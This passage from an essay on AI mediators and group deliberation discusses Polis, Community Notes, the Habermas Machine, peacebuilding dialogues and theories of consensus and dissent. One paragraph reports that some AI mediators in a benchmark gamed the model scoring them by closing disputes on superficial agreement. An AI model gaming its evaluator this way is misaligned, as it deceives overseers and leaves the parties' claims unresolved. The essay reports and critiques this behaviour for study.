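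Still, this only removes the part of a disagreement that people had imagined. In the Habermas Machine experiments, people who just rated each other's opinions barely changed their views on the questions. So learning what Iris really thinks may improve Joan's opinion of Iris much more than it changes her view on votes at 16.

Accuracy can also work against agreement. If Joan wrongly believes that Iris would settle for votes at 17, an honest mediator should correct her, and she will then see that they disagree more than she had thought. Someone who accepts this argument therefore wants people to have true beliefs about each other, even though this will often, but not always, reduce disagreement.

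### Finding agreement and producing it

Enríquez and colleagues distinguish AI that discovers consensus among positions people have already expressed from AI that generates consensus statements. They think the first helps people deliberate, while the second risks replacing their deliberation. They warn that if an AI manufactures agreement through persuasion, people may miss the civic learning that makes agreement valuable and gives them a reason to feel bound by it.

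The argument from mistaken beliefs supports only helping people find agreement they already have, since there is no error to correct where they really do differ. The argument from joint action also supports creating new agreement, because a group that needs a plan needs one even if its members don't yet share one. Habermas's theory would allow a mediator to help create agreement as long as people are persuaded by reasons.

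In practice, it can be hard to tell whether a mediator has found agreement or created it. The Habermas Machine writes new text, but that text may express something all five people already believed and none had put into words. And a platform that only displays opinions can change them. The Computational Democracy Project, which maintains Polis, acknowledges this in *Criticisms of the Methodology*. Observers have asked whether Polis surveys a population or develops consensus, especially as participants may see the results while still taking part. One test would be to show the winning statements to similar people who had not taken part. If they liked the statements just as much, the agreement was probably there to begin with.

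### How Polis looks for common ground

Polis groups people who vote alike by estimating the votes they didn't cast and placing everyone on a two-dimensional map. It then looks for statements that people in every group tend to approve of. This is a form of *bridging*, which means selecting statements that win approval from people who usually disagree.

The Computational Democracy Project's *Group Informed Consensus* gives the formula. For each group, Polis estimates the probability that a random member will agree with the statement:

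p = (number who agreed + 1) / (number who voted + 2)

The added 1 and 2 keep a handful of votes from counting too much. If three members of a group voted and all agreed, p is 4/5 rather than 1, and if nobody voted, p is 1/2. The statement's score is the product of these estimates over all k groups:

score = p₁ × p₂ × … × pₖ

Suppose there are two groups. One statement has estimated agreement of 0.8 in the first group and 0.7 in the second, and another has 1.0 and 0.2. Ignoring the small correction, the first statement scores 0.56 (0.8 × 0.7) and the second scores 0.20. If 90% of the participants belong to the first group, the second statement has more supporters overall, 92% against 79%, and would win a simple vote. Polis ranks it lower because most of the smaller group rejects it. The designers intended this as protection against the "tyranny of the majority".

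*The Structure of Bridging* (Blair, de Raaij and colleagues, 2026) points out a stranger consequence of multiplying. Imagine 100 people in groups of 70 and 30, and two statements that 60 people each approve. If 60% of each group approves the first statement, it scores 0.6 × 0.6 = 0.36. If 30 of the 70 and all of the 30 approve the second, it scores about 0.43, although most of the larger group doesn't approve it. Remesh uses the lowest approval rate in any group instead of the product, so the evenly supported statement wins, 0.6 to 0.43.

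Blair and colleagues mainly criticize both platforms for relying on a single division into groups. People who vote together on taxes may split over religion, so a statement that unites the tax camps could still divide believers from non-believers. To score a statement, they propose dividing the participants by whether they approve each of the other statements, scoring the statement on each division, and averaging the scores.

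### Community Notes and the price of cross-camp approval

Community Notes is a feature of the social network X that lets users write short notes correcting or adding context to misleading posts. Other users rate the notes, and X displays the ones that pass. Until March 2022, a note needed only majority approval (Bertani, Mohammadi and Yasseri, 2026, *Algorithmic Intervention Decreases Polarization in Content Moderation*). Since then, it has needed approval from people with different points of view.

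The software works out who disagrees with whom from the ratings alone. It counts "helpful" as 1, "somewhat helpful" as 0.5 and "not helpful" as 0, and models the rating that user u gives note n as

rating = μ + iᵤ + iₙ + fᵤ × fₙ

Here μ is the general tendency of ratings to be high or low, and iᵤ is how generous this user is. The factors fᵤ and fₙ place the user and the note on a scale of viewpoints, with 0 in the middle. If both are on the same side, their product is positive and the predicted rating goes up. The remaining term, iₙ, is the note's helpfulness after the software has allowed for viewpoint. X's basic rule is to publish a note if iₙ is above 0.4 and fₙ is between −0.5 and 0.5 (Truong, Wu and colleagues, 2025, *Community Notes are Vulnerable to Rater Bias and Manipulation*). The full system has further models and filters.

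Suppose the users form two camps, at −1 and +1, all of them are equally generous (iᵤ = 0), and μ is 0.2. The first camp gives a partisan note an average rating of 0.9 and the second gives it 0.1, which gives iₙ = 0.3 and fₙ = −0.4, so X doesn't publish it. Another note gets 0.8 and 0.7, which gives iₙ = 0.55 and fₙ = −0.05, so X publishes it. If nine in ten raters came from the first camp, the partisan note would have the higher plain average, 0.82 against 0.79.

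Most notes never appear. *Two Fault Lines* (Andreou and Sirivianos, 2026) found that X had published 10.85% of the notes in its data, which run up to June 2026. R Street's *AI Writers on Community Notes* gives rates of 8.9% for notes by humans and 18.0% for notes by AI accounts from September 2025 to March 2026. *Consensus Stability of Community Notes on X* (2026) found that 30.2% of the notes that initially qualified for display later disappeared.

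Some of the unpublished notes should not be published, so these rates don't measure how many good ones X fails to show. The best-known figure comes from a 2024 report on election misinformation by the Center for Countering Digital Hate. *Community Notes* (2025) reports that 74% of the accurate notes in that report did not get enough agreement to be published. In simulations by Truong and colleagues with realistic numbers of ratings, more than 40% of helpful notes went unpublished under every condition.

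The cross-camp requirement causes only part of this loss. R Street found that the vast majority of notes don't get enough ratings. When Truong and colleagues simulated an unpolarized population in which everyone rated every note, only 1.3% of helpful notes went unpublished. That scenario differed in other ways too, but the result suggests that a shortage of ratings explains much of the loss. *Needs More Ratings* (2026) proposes a different selection rule that would let good notes appear more often.

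The choice of camps also matters. Andreou and Sirivianos found a second line of disagreement, largely independent of left and right, which they interpret as trust in institutions. Among notes that had at least 100 ratings and barely divided people politically, X published 71.5% of those least divisive on this second line and 11.7% of the most divisive. Some of the rejected notes may just be less helpful. But when both trusting and distrustful conservatives like a note, that is also agreement between people who disagree, and the present model can't record it.

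Requiring broad approval also gives small groups a veto. In another of Truong and colleagues' simulations, the system stopped publishing any helpful notes once about 12% of raters consistently marked them down.

In return, the notes tend to be accurate. *Needs More Ratings* cites a study in which medical professionals judged 98% of notes on COVID-19 vaccines accurate. It also reports that notes have typically become visible only after about 80% of a post's engagement has happened.

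The case for aiming at agreement is much stronger for joint decisions than for questions of fact. A ceasefire can't work unless both sides accept it. But a note about vaccines can be accurate no matter who approves of it, so agreement between camps is only indirect evidence of its accuracy, and requiring agreement can keep true information from people who need it.

### Israeli and Palestinian peacebuilders

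Between April and July 2024, during the war in Gaza, more than 100 Israeli and Palestinian peacebuilders tried to find demands they could make together. Konya, Thorburn and colleagues ran the process with the Alliance for Middle East Peace, a network of civil society organizations, and describe it in *Using Collective Dialogues and AI to Find Common Ground* (2025). They used Remesh and OpenAI's GPT-4 models.

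The organizers treated Israeli Jews, Palestinians from the West Bank and Gaza, and Palestinian citizens of Israel as three sides. Each side began with its own dialogue. The first group would have to take part without any reassuring results from the others. Because of the imbalance of power, the organizers asked the Israeli Jews to go first.

In the separate dialogues, each side listed "red lines" it would not cross itself and lines it would not let the other side cross. The two sides' lists were more compatible than one might expect. For example, Palestinians from the West Bank and Gaza would not accept calls for forced displacement, and Israeli Jews had said they would not talk of deporting Palestinians.

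Around 120 people then took part in a joint dialogue in Hebrew, Arabic and English. They answered questions anonymously and voted on each other's answers, and software estimated the votes they hadn't cast. The organizers picked out promising answers using both the approval rate on the side that approved of them least and a version of the Community Notes model. GPT-4 combined these answers into clear statements meant to keep people's own phrases. Native speakers corrected the wording, and representatives of the different sides reviewed it. In the final round, everyone voted on every statement, and the organizers counted only the votes people had cast.

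The group produced five demands to world leaders, and at least 90% of participants on each side agreed with each demand. All sides ranked "an immediate ceasefire and release of all hostages" first, with at least 92% support on each side. The group's five messages to people in the region each had at least 84% support on every side. Of these, support was highest for recognizing both peoples' right to self-determination (at least 96% on every side) and lowest for demanding an end to occupation and settlement expansion (at least 84%).

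These figures come from the least favourable side, so a large group could not raise them by outnumbering a small one. According to Konya and colleagues, the language model took a few hours to do a kind of drafting that can take negotiators months in politically sensitive settings.

The participants had all chosen to work for peace, so we can't infer from the results what most Israelis or Palestinians would accept. The organizers published only some of the results, partly to keep anyone from using the rest to stir up division. The study had no control group, and the published figures don't show whether people's views changed, so the process may have mostly revealed agreement that already existed. That would still have been useful, because the prevailing view at the time was that the two sides were unlikely to find meaningful common ground.

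### Agreement or vagueness?

One objection is that joint texts succeed by being vague. Konya and colleagues note that diverse groups usually agree more easily on anodyne or abstract statements than on concrete ones, so a method based only on agreement may favour statements that are no use as the basis for a peace agreement. Their own results don't fit this pattern neatly, since a ceasefire is a concrete demand and it did very well.

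Tessler and colleagues have the same worry about using the Habermas Machine with very large groups. They see it as a problem of oversight, because the harder it is for people to check a statement against a thousand opinions, the greater the risk of rewarding a system for text that only looks good.

People do the same thing when they are trying to raise a score. Ravi, Gokhale and colleagues (2026), in *Agora*, asked 44 students to write policies on the minimum wage and on whether companies should prefer domestic applicants. An AI had earlier interviewed 90 people, and a language model predicted how much each of them would support each draft. Students could revise their drafts repeatedly, and those with the most support won $50. Some students could listen to the interviewees explain their views, while others saw only the predicted support.

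Both groups of students raised average support from about 50% to between 70 and 75%. But those who saw only the numbers were less likely to acknowledge other perspectives in their drafts (0.31 against 0.59 on a scale from 0 to 1). One of them described adding more and more words to "mask the meaning" of the statement. Even a student who had heard the interviews concluded that "the less you say, it seems better". A model predicted this support, so we don't know whether real voters would have backed the statements.

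Cass Sunstein's *Incompletely Theorized Agreements* (1995) defends leaving some things unsaid, arguing that people can often agree on what to do without agreeing on why. Some want to protect endangered species because they think humans have duties to nature, others because they want stable ecosystems, and others because an obscure plant might contain a useful medicine. They can all support the same law, whereas agreeing on a philosophy of nature first might take too long to save the species.

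Sunstein thinks such agreements also let people show respect, since nobody has to attack anyone else's deepest convictions. The losing side gives up only a particular decision, and everyone can revise their views later. But he acknowledges that people can agree on something unjust, and that they sometimes need a deeper theory to see that it is.

Now suppose a mediator offers Joan and Iris this sentence: "Young people should be well prepared before they get the vote." Both give it 7 out of 7. Joan takes it to mean that the voting age should stay at 18 because younger people aren't ready. Iris takes it to mean that schools should teach politics from the age of 14, so that everyone is ready at 16. If Parliament asked them what to do next, they would give opposite answers.

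In Sunstein's example of endangered species, people want the same law for different reasons. It doesn't apply to Joan and Iris, who accept the same sentence but want different laws. The earlier statement, about teaching more politics whatever happens to the voting age and starting with local elections if it comes down, is much closer to what he defends. Joan may want the lessons because she thinks 18-year-olds vote carelessly, and Iris because she wants 16-year-olds to be ready, but both would expect the same lessons on the timetable.

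Sunstein does see a use for agreement on abstractions. People drafting a constitution can all endorse free speech while disagreeing about which speech it covers, and without such clauses they might never finish. But a constitution usually comes with courts that decide what the clauses mean. Joan and Iris have no court, so their sentence doesn't give them a common plan and, under the argument from joint action, doesn't count as a success for the mediator.

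A mediator can't tell the two statements apart from ratings on a 7-point scale, but could do so by asking each person, before the final vote, what the statement would require in a few specific cases. For example, the mediator could ask whether a 16-year-old who has taken the classes should be able to vote next year. If Joan says no and Iris says yes, the mediator should revise the text or note in it that they disagree on this point.

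Something similar happened in the peacebuilding project. One of the Israeli participants' red lines was "the justification for the attack on October 7". When a small group of Israeli and Palestinian facilitators and stakeholders reviewed it, some worried that it would stop people from explaining why the attack had happened. After talking it through, they agreed that calling the attack morally right would cross the line but analysing its causes would not. Konya and colleagues report that this distinction applied to many later statements, and that it gave people a way to begin difficult conversations, by saying what they would not justify before offering an explanation.

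## The case for protecting disagreement

If a mediator persuades Joan to support votes at 16, the group may find it easier to act, but it loses its firmest critic of the change. Defenders of disagreement think losses like this matter for four different reasons, some of which leave more room for agreement than others.

### Mill on the use of critics

The classic argument comes from *On Liberty* (1859), in which the philosopher John Stuart Mill attacks the silencing of unpopular opinions by law or social pressure. He gives four grounds:

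1. The silenced opinion may be true. Anyone who is sure that it isn't assumes that they can't be wrong.
2. Even if it is mostly false, it may contain some truth that the prevailing opinion lacks.
3. Even if the prevailing opinion is entirely true, people who never have to defend it will hold it "in the manner of a prejudice", with little grasp of the reasons for it.
4. In time they lose sight of what it means, and it stops affecting how they live.

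Suppose Iris is right about votes at 16 and everyone comes to agree with her. Ten years later, somebody proposes votes at 14. Only people who remember the argument with Joan, and not just its conclusion, can work out which of the reasons for 16 also apply at 14.

Mill's argument is an objection only to mediators that keep some opinions from being heard. In the Habermas Machine, Joan's reasons reach Iris only if a group statement includes them. The speed-limit statement from DeepMind's earlier system included one participant's reasons but left out the demand they supported, and Mill would want the other two participants to have heard both.

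Mill expected the number of undisputed truths to grow, and thought one could almost measure human well-being by that number. He regretted, though, that people would lose practice in defending those truths, and he wanted teachers to find a substitute for that practice, as Socrates had done by questioning people who thought they understood something. The AI facilitator built by Córdova and colleagues can provide such a substitute by playing devil's advocate. But Mill also insisted that people should hear objections from someone who believes them, and by that standard a chatbot instructed to disagree is a poor replacement for a person who actually disagrees.

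### Mouffe on enemies and adversaries

Mill thought argument brings people closer to the truth. Mouffe (2000), in *Deliberative Democracy or Agonistic Pluralism*, argues that some political conflicts have no rational solution. Citizens of a democracy may all believe in liberty and equality, but they interpret these principles in conflicting ways, and no discussion can show that one interpretation is correct. Mouffe compares accepting an opponent's view to a conversion. Every settlement therefore excludes someone, and calling it a rational consensus hides the exclusion.

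She also expects harm from too much consensus. If the main parties offer voters no real choice, some voters lose interest and others attach their passions to religious, moral or ethnic identities, which lead to conflicts that democratic politics has more trouble managing.

Mouffe's remedy is to turn *antagonism*, a struggle between enemies, into *agonism*, a struggle between adversaries. Joan treats Iris as an adversary if she fights Iris's ideas but accepts Iris's right to defend them. They are loyal to the same principles but disagree about what those principles require, which Mouffe calls a "conflictual consensus."

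On this view, a mediator should try to reduce hostility but not disagreement. Some evidence suggests this is possible. In the experiment by Argyle and colleagues, an AI assistant made people more willing to let their political opponents speak but did not change anyone's policy positions. Mouffe might still object to an assistant that makes political talk calmer, because she wants democracies to mobilize passions rather than remove them from public life.

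Mouffe's predictions about apathy and extremism are plausible, but her paper doesn't test them. She also underestimates how much of politics is open to reasoned argument. Joan may oppose votes at 16 partly because she expects few 16-year-olds to turn out, and evidence from places that have tried it could change her mind. Mouffe also ties the legitimacy of any political order to successful power, which makes it hard for her to explain why one settlement is fairer than another.

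People who will never agree on principles still have to settle practical questions, such as the voting age. Mouffe accepts compromises on such questions as long as people see them as "temporary respites in an ongoing confrontation". A mediator could follow her advice by drafting a compromise that states what each side gave up and when they can reopen the question.

### What happens after people agree

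The consensus paradox concerns the next discussion. Friberg-Fernros and Karlsson Schaffer, in *The consensus paradox*, derive it from ideas that many supporters of deliberation already hold:

1. Deliberation improves decisions because people who disagree make each other give reasons.
2. Deliberation ideally ends in consensus.
3. After a consensus, nobody is left to make the others give reasons.
4. So the closer deliberation comes to its ideal, the worse the conditions for deliberating again.

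People need to deliberate again because facts change and because immigrants and new generations have to live under rules they had no part in making. An unexamined agreement can also affect decisions on other questions. Friberg-Fernros and Karlsson Schaffer imagine a parliament that unanimously bans abortion on the ground that an embryo is a human being. Years later, it has to decide whether scientists may use embryos in research. The same premise matters again, but nobody has questioned it since the ban.

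They suggest three ways consensus could do this damage. People stop developing new arguments, forget the old ones (as Mill feared), and become afraid to depart from what everyone else seems to think. For the last, they cite Solomon Asch's experiments of the 1950s, in which people gave obviously wrong answers to simple questions after everyone else in the room, all working for the experimenter, had done so.

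When Friberg-Fernros and Karlsson Schaffer wrote, nobody had tested the paradox directly. They proposed having groups discuss an issue twice, with new information in between, to see whether the groups that agreed most the first time gave fewer or weaker reasons the second time. The nearest evidence was mixed. A review of research on small groups had found that conflict can improve decisions, but a study of parliaments had found that politicians justified their positions better on less polarized issues. Friberg-Fernros and Karlsson Schaffer reply that both findings concern debate before a decision, and that a debate can be unpolarized and still contain disagreement. Their reply is fair, but it leaves the paradox with little direct support.

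Wojciechowska (2019), in *Completely Theorized Agreements*, replies that when a group is trying to find the truth, full consensus need not make its later deliberation any worse than partial consensus would. Her title reverses Sunstein's "incompletely theorized agreements", which leave their reasons unstated. An agreement that includes its reasons is easier to test later. If Joan and Iris agree on votes at 16 because they expect voting early to become a habit, they know to check in ten years whether it has.

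The paradox is also weaker for group statements than for real consensus, since people can endorse a statement and keep their own opinions. Participants in the Habermas Machine's experiments mostly reported no change in their views, so they could presumably still argue with each other afterward. Conformity is the exception, because it requires only the appearance of consensus. If a council publishes a statement as the view of the whole group, Joan may conclude that she is the only one with doubts. Publishing the spread of ratings next to the statement would be an easy precaution.

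Friberg-Fernros and Karlsson Schaffer recommend that groups protect dissent after a decision rather than avoid agreement. They suggest devil's advocates for small groups, and judicial review, whistleblowing and civil disobedience for whole societies. An AI mediator could help by storing the losing arguments and raising them again when the group next meets.

### Solving a problem or making a prediction

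Hélène Landemore and Scott Page think the value of disagreement depends on the task. Their argument, which Landemore and David Estlund summarize in *The Epistemic Value of Democratic Deliberation* (2018), starts by distinguishing three roles that consensus can play. Consensus puts people under pressure to agree when it is the goal, and it gives everyone a veto when it is the rule for stopping. It can also be an outcome that people reach by pursuing the truth and finding it.

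When a group is solving a problem, consensus is a good outcome because it suggests that nobody can think of a better answer. Estlund and Landemore illustrate this with the film *12 Angry Men*. One juror shows that the murder weapon, a supposedly rare knife, is easy to buy. Another explains from experience how people handle such a knife, and all twelve eventually agree to acquit. The experiment with the three job candidates used a task of this kind.

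In prediction, several ways of thinking may fit the evidence about equally well. Landemore and Page then recommend "positive dissensus", in which people keep their different forecasts and the group combines them. A standard formula shows why this can help:

(error of the average forecast)² = average of (each person's error)² − average of (each forecast's distance from the average)²

Suppose Joan predicts that 30% of 16-year-olds will vote, Iris predicts 60%, and 50% do. Their squared errors are 400 and 100, which average 250. Their average forecast is 45%, which has a squared error of 25. The difference of 225 is the square of 15, the number of points between each forecast and the average. If Iris had persuaded Joan to predict 60%, the squared error of their average forecast would have been 100, and if Joan had persuaded Iris to predict 30%, it would have been 400.

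But if they had both settled on 45%, the forecast would have been just as good. Agreement therefore doesn't have to make a prediction worse. The danger is that people will adopt the figure of whoever argues best, or stop using the separate methods they will need for the next forecast.

Stafford's *How to outsmart a crowd of 5000 people in 4 minutes* describes an experiment in which members of a large live audience estimated quantities alone, then discussed them in small groups for a minute to reach a joint answer. The average of four groups' joint answers was more accurate than the average of 1,400 individual answers. Reaching agreement in small groups evidently did no harm, as long as several groups did it separately. But people also gave individual answers after the discussion, and the average of all these was more accurate than the average of all the groups' joint answers. For estimates,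 the best procedure was to let people talk and then give their own answers, even if these differed from the group's. The questions covered only trivia and general knowledge (WBGO, 2018), so the result may not carry over to political forecasts.

Landemore's wider case for diversity also relies on a theorem by Page and Lu Hong. According to the theorem, under certain conditions, a random group of problem solvers does better than a group of the best individual solvers, who tend to think alike and get stuck in the same places. *Fatal errors and misuse of mathematics in the Hong-Page Theorem* (Romaniega, 2023) disputes both the theorem and Landemore's use of it, and argues that ability is indispensable. This dispute doesn't affect the formula for averaging forecasts.

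The diversity in the theorem is also diversity in how people think about a shared goal. Estlund and Landemore acknowledge that differences in fundamental goals would get in the way. So this argument gives Joan and Iris a reason to keep their separate forecasts of turnout, but no reason to keep disagreeing about what a country owes its 16-year-olds.

### Deciding without agreeing

All four arguments face the practical objection that groups have to decide. The usual answer is a vote. Landemore (2009), in *Majority Rule and the Wisdom of Crowds*, imagines friends lost in a forest. They talk and agree to stay together, but some want to walk north and others north-west. They vote, north wins, and everybody walks north, but the losers don't have to pretend they have changed their minds.

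People who lose a vote may even have a reason to trust the result. If each voter independently has a 51% chance of choosing the better of two options, a majority of 6 to 4 is right about 52% of the time, and a majority of 600 to 400 is almost certainly right. This is the logic of the Condorcet jury theorem. The calculation assumes that people judge independently, so the majority is weaker evidence if a mediator has nudged them all in one direction. It also assumes that one option is better, so in a dispute about values, the losers' reason to accept the vote has to be that it was fair.

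Landemore treats discussion and voting as complementary steps. Discussion can narrow the options and remove misunderstandings, and a vote can settle what remains. Voting wouldn't help the couple or the two armies from the previous section, who can't outvote each other. But where people accept majority decisions, a mediator has much less reason to keep pressing for consensus.

### Palomo Hernández against the Habermas Machine

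Palomo Hernández raises several of these concerns about one system, DeepMind's Habermas Machine. In a 2025 critique, he asks what idea of democracy its design contains. He relies on what DeepMind's researchers published because the system was not open to the public.

His main complaint is that the machine has to produce agreement. Participants can't end the process by concluding that their positions are irreconcilable, and a session without an agreement would count as a failure. He thinks deliberation can succeed without agreement, by improving people's arguments and making the eventual decision more legitimate.

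The process always produces a winning statement, as he says, but that statement isn't necessarily an agreement. Five people could each rate the winner 2 out of 7, and the ratings would show that they disagreed with it. The deeper problem is that a system can learn to settle for superficial agreement when agreement is the measure of success. *ProMediConv* (2026), a test of AI mediators in legal disputes, found that some exploited the model that scored them and closed the dialogue on a superficial agreement before dealing with everyone's claims. These mediators did well on a measure that rewarded short dialogues, but a measure that followed each party separately exposed the problem.

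Palomo Hernández also objects that participants never argue with each other. They only write opinions and judge statements alone, which he compares to the way factories divide work into simple, repetitive tasks. Because participants exchange no arguments, he attributes their changes of position to the machine's "imposition of a potential agreement".

People could reject every draft, and most kept their original view, so "imposition" is too strong a word. Some reasons do pass between participants through the statements. Estlund and Landemore mention work by Goodin and Niemeyer, who argue that even in face-to-face forums people change their minds mainly through private reflection on the briefing material. If so, the lack of conversation may do less harm than Palomo Hernández thinks. But Joan still can't ask Iris what she meant or make her answer an objection, and Mill thought that people learn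 the grounds of their own opinions through such exchanges.

His third objection concerns the choice of questions. A language model generated them from examples written by the researchers, such as "Are horoscopes good for people to read?" The word "further" in another example, about increasing corporate taxes, may suggest that these taxes have already gone up a lot. The researchers removed questions that they thought likely to provoke extremist, discriminatory or offensive comments, but did not publish definitions of these terms. Palomo Hernández thinks that choosing questions this way conflicts with the political scientist Robert Dahl's principle that the members of a democratic association should control its agenda. Looking for "potentially divisive" questions also leaves out things that people agree on but perhaps shouldn't.

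He concedes that generating questions isn't strictly part of the machine, and that a group could bring its own. The objection therefore applies mainly to the experiments, where removing offensive questions is an ordinary precaution. In public use, who chose the questions would matter a great deal.

Palomo Hernández's criticism that the Habermas Machine maximizes average satisfaction is partly out of date. DeepMind's earlier system did that, but the Habermas Machine counts rankings. Still, both systems look for the text that best fits the preferences people bring or form on their own, while he thinks deliberation should help people work out together what they ought to want.

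### What Habermas meant

Palomo Hernández thinks the developers misunderstood Habermas as expecting ideal deliberation to produce agreement. He points to a 2022 article in which Habermas calls consensus "unattainable" but says people who deliberate must be open to agreeing, since someone who only wants to impose a position is acting strategically. They need not actually agree, and any result must stay open to challenge. *Accountable Human-AI Deliberation with LLMs* (2026) reports a similar argument from Volpe (2025), who treats consensus as a precondition of the right kind of discussion rather than its purpose.

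But Friberg-Fernros and Karlsson Schaffer share the developers' reading that Habermas's earlier books make rational consensus the test of a legitimate decision. *Deliberation after Consensus*, by Friberg-Fernros, Karlsson Schaffer and Holst, reports that many theorists of deliberation have changed their view of consensus, while some still defend the original ideal.

The two readings of Habermas are easier to reconcile than the dispute suggests, because five people may still disagree after an hour about a rule that everyone could accept under ideal conditions. Neither reading supports judging a mediator by how much agreement it produces.

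DeepMind's researchers partly anticipated this criticism in their 2024 paper, acknowledging that "a plurality of views may persist" after deliberation and that endorsing a group statement may amount to settled disagreement. All five participants could rate a statement 7 out of 7 even if it recorded their disagreement, such as "We disagree about lowering the voting age, but we all want schools to teach more politics."

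Palomo Hernández quotes the line about plurality and replies that the design treats the final statement as settling the question. But a group can reopen a question at any time, and the statements in the experiments were not binding. A more serious concern is that the selection process may remove sentences that admit disagreement. The reward model favours statements people are likely to endorse, so whether these sentences remain depends on whether readers prefer honesty about disagreement or a smoother statement. Researchers could check this, since Tessler and colleagues note that the questions and data are public.

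### Several statements instead of one

A mediator can also keep differences visible by producing more than one statement. *Habermolt* explains that *generative social choice*, a method from Fish and colleagues, guarantees that a set of statements represents people's written opinions proportionally.

Suppose 100 residents discuss the voting age and the mediator may publish five statements. Each statement should then represent 20 people. Forty-five residents want to keep the age at 18, 25 want to lower it to 16 for all elections, 20 want to lower it for local elections only, and 10 want to raise it to 21.

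Simply choosing the five most popular statements would work badly. Five versions of "keep it at 18" could get 45 votes each and take every place. Generative social choice instead proceeds in rounds. In the first, a language model looks for the statement that 20 people would rate as highly as possible, judging each candidate by the least enthusiastic of its 20 strongest supporters. The method assigns those 20 people to the statement, sets them aside and repeats the search among the remaining 80. After five rounds, the result might look like this:

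| Statement | People assigned to it |
|---|---|
| Keep the voting age at 18, because younger people have too little experience | 20 of the 45 who want 18 |
| Keep it at 18 until schools teach politics properly | 20 more of the 45 |
| Lower it to 16 for all elections | 20 of the 25 who want this |
| Lower it to 16 for local elections only | All 20 who want this |
| Teach more politics in schools, whatever the voting age | The other 5 who want 18, the other 5 who want 16 for all elections, and the 10 who want 21 |

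The method guarantees that if 20 people would all rate a missing statement at or above some level, say 6 out of 7, at least one of them has been assigned a statement they rate that highly. In the round when the method assigned the first of these 20 people, all 20 were still available, so the missing statement was a candidate. The method would have chosen either that statement or one that its own 20 supporters all rated 6 or more. The person assigned in that round therefore has a statement they rate 6 or more.

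The ten people who want a voting age of 21 get no statement of their own because a group needs 20 people to qualify. They would qualify if there were ten statements. The guarantee also assumes that the language model finds the best statement in each round and predicts everyone's ratings correctly, which real models can do only approximately.

This format suits Mill's argument, since readers see the main positions and even two different reasons for the same one. It also makes the paradox less threatening, because nobody can mistake five statements for a consensus. But polling staff can't follow five statements at once. If the residents have to decide, they still need a vote or a compromise afterwards, and the slate shows them the options.

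KITA AI (2026) goes further and reports non-convergence as a result. A mediator that can do this has less reason to use a vague sentence to hide disagreement. But it might give up too early, so a useful report would include exactly where people disagree and what could still change their minds. For Joan and Iris, it might list that both want more politics lessons, that they disagree about whether 16-year-olds are owed a vote, and that Joan would reconsider if turnout in a local trial were high.

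## The case for aiming at understanding instead of agreement

On a third view of mediation, a mediator should help people disagree better, so that they know what their dispute is about, can state the other side's reasons and remain willing to hear them. They may also end up closer together as a by-product. On this view, a list of what Joan and Iris agree on, what they dispute and what might change their minds would be a success, even though it would not bring them any closer together.

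If Joan stopped opposing votes at 16, people who want to protect disagreement would regret losing a critic of the policy. People who aim at understanding would ask why she changed her mind, and would not object if she did so because she finally understood Iris's argument.

A change of position can mean several things. *Can Generative AI help people navigate Radical Moral Disagreements?* (Hohnen-Ford, Chen and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of somebody who moves from 7 to 4 on an immigration scale after a short conversation with an AI. The person may have reconsidered, been tired, or deferred to a machine that sounded authoritative. The scale shows the same three-point change in each case, so a designer who optimizes for movement may weaken people's convictions and count that as progress. Hohnen-Ford and colleagues call choosing a better target "the goal problem".

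CONSIDER's designers are mainly concerned with disputes such as abortion, where each side has a coherent set of values and there is often no principled middle position. Their prototype presents one user with an opposing opinion written by a language model. It aims to make the user's own values clearer, which Mill thought a good opponent could do even for someone who was already right. They chose a private conversation because arguing about such subjects with others now carries social risks that put many people off. They have so far described a design but given no evidence that it works. Even a user who understands a chatbot's case for lowering the voting age to 16 may not understand Iris's case for it.

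### Agreeing on what the dispute is about

"Understanding" is a vague aim, but *Reconciling Pluralism and Consensus as Political Ideals* (Dryzek and Niemeyer, 2006) defines part of it precisely. People reach *meta-consensus* when they agree on which values, beliefs or options are legitimate or at stake, without agreeing on the answer. The paper's main example is the Bloomfield Track, a road through protected rainforest in the far north of Australia. The road officially serves an isolated community, but tourists use it more. People who disagreed about its future fell into three groups.

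| Group | Most important value | Belief about the road | Preference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pragmatists | The community's needs | It helps the community | Keep it |
| Preservationists | The environment | It harms the environment | Close it |
| Optimists | The environment, though the community matters too | It helps the environment, for example because tourists come to care about the forest | Keep it |

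A mediator who asked only whether to keep the road would find two camps. But the Optimists and the Preservationists have the same top priority and disagree about the facts, so an ecologist might help settle their dispute. The Optimists and the Pragmatists want the same policy for different reasons, and they could start to disagree as soon as someone proposed a version of the road that served residents but damaged the forest.

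*Normative meta-consensus* is agreement that the disputed values are legitimate. Here it means that all three groups accept both the community's needs and the forest as proper concerns, while still ranking them differently. In a citizens' jury on the road, none of the 12 jurors was hostile to either value before or after the discussion. They at first assumed that any gain for one had to be a loss for the other, but later saw that it didn't have to be.

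*Epistemic meta-consensus* is agreement that a disputed belief is credible and relevant, even among people who don't hold it. A Pragmatist might doubt that the road will open up new areas to developers, but accept that a reasonable person could believe it and that it would matter if true. The jurors came to find this claim more credible, though they still disputed it, and came to find claims about the road's benefits to the community less credible.

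*Preference meta-consensus* is agreement on what the choice is. The jury had five options, which people could arrange by how much access each allowed, from sealing the road with bitumen to closing it. The jurors eventually decided that the real choice was whether to close the road or keep it open, since any road would bring development.

At the start, no option was the first choice of more than four of the 12 jurors. By the end, seven wanted to close the road, which was at one end of the range of options rather than a compromise, and five still disagreed. The jurors understood the choice better by then, but a mediator built to find the middle would have had trouble producing this result.

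The road didn't touch anyone's identity very deeply. Dryzek and Niemeyer's harder case is a dialogue on HIV policy in Colorado, where a human mediator worked with 60 to 70 people, including gay activists and fundamentalist Christians who had campaigned against gay rights. The activists insisted that AIDS was a public health issue and not a moral one, while the Christians thought it was entirely moral. After months of meetings, both sides signed a text saying that prevention methods should suit communities with "a range of moral perspectives". The text covered moral education in schools, which the activists disliked, and sexually explicit material for gay men, which the Christians disliked.

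Neither side had come to accept the other's way of life. After they reached the agreement, a conversation about whether being gay was a choice seemed likely to turn into a fight, and the mediator suggested that everyone go home. So people can recognize each other's values as legitimate considerations for a policy without liking each other much, and a mediator may lose too much time by waiting for them to do so.

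A meta-consensus can also accept too many views as legitimate. Dryzek and Niemeyer warn that campaigners against racial discrimination might have weakened their case if they had accepted racist values as legitimate. Every meta-consensus leaves some views out, and a mediator that aims at understanding still has to let people argue about which ones.

### A circle and a line

Meta-consensus has a practical use when a group has to vote. Suppose Joan, Sue and Iris must choose between three rules:

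- A: Keep the voting age at 18.
- B: Lower it to 16 for local elections only.
- C: Lower it to 16 for all elections.

Joan ranks them A, B, C. Sue would like a local trial and ranks them B, C, A. Iris ranks them C, A, B, because she thinks people who can vote for a council but not for Parliament are second-class voters, and she would rather wait for the full reform.

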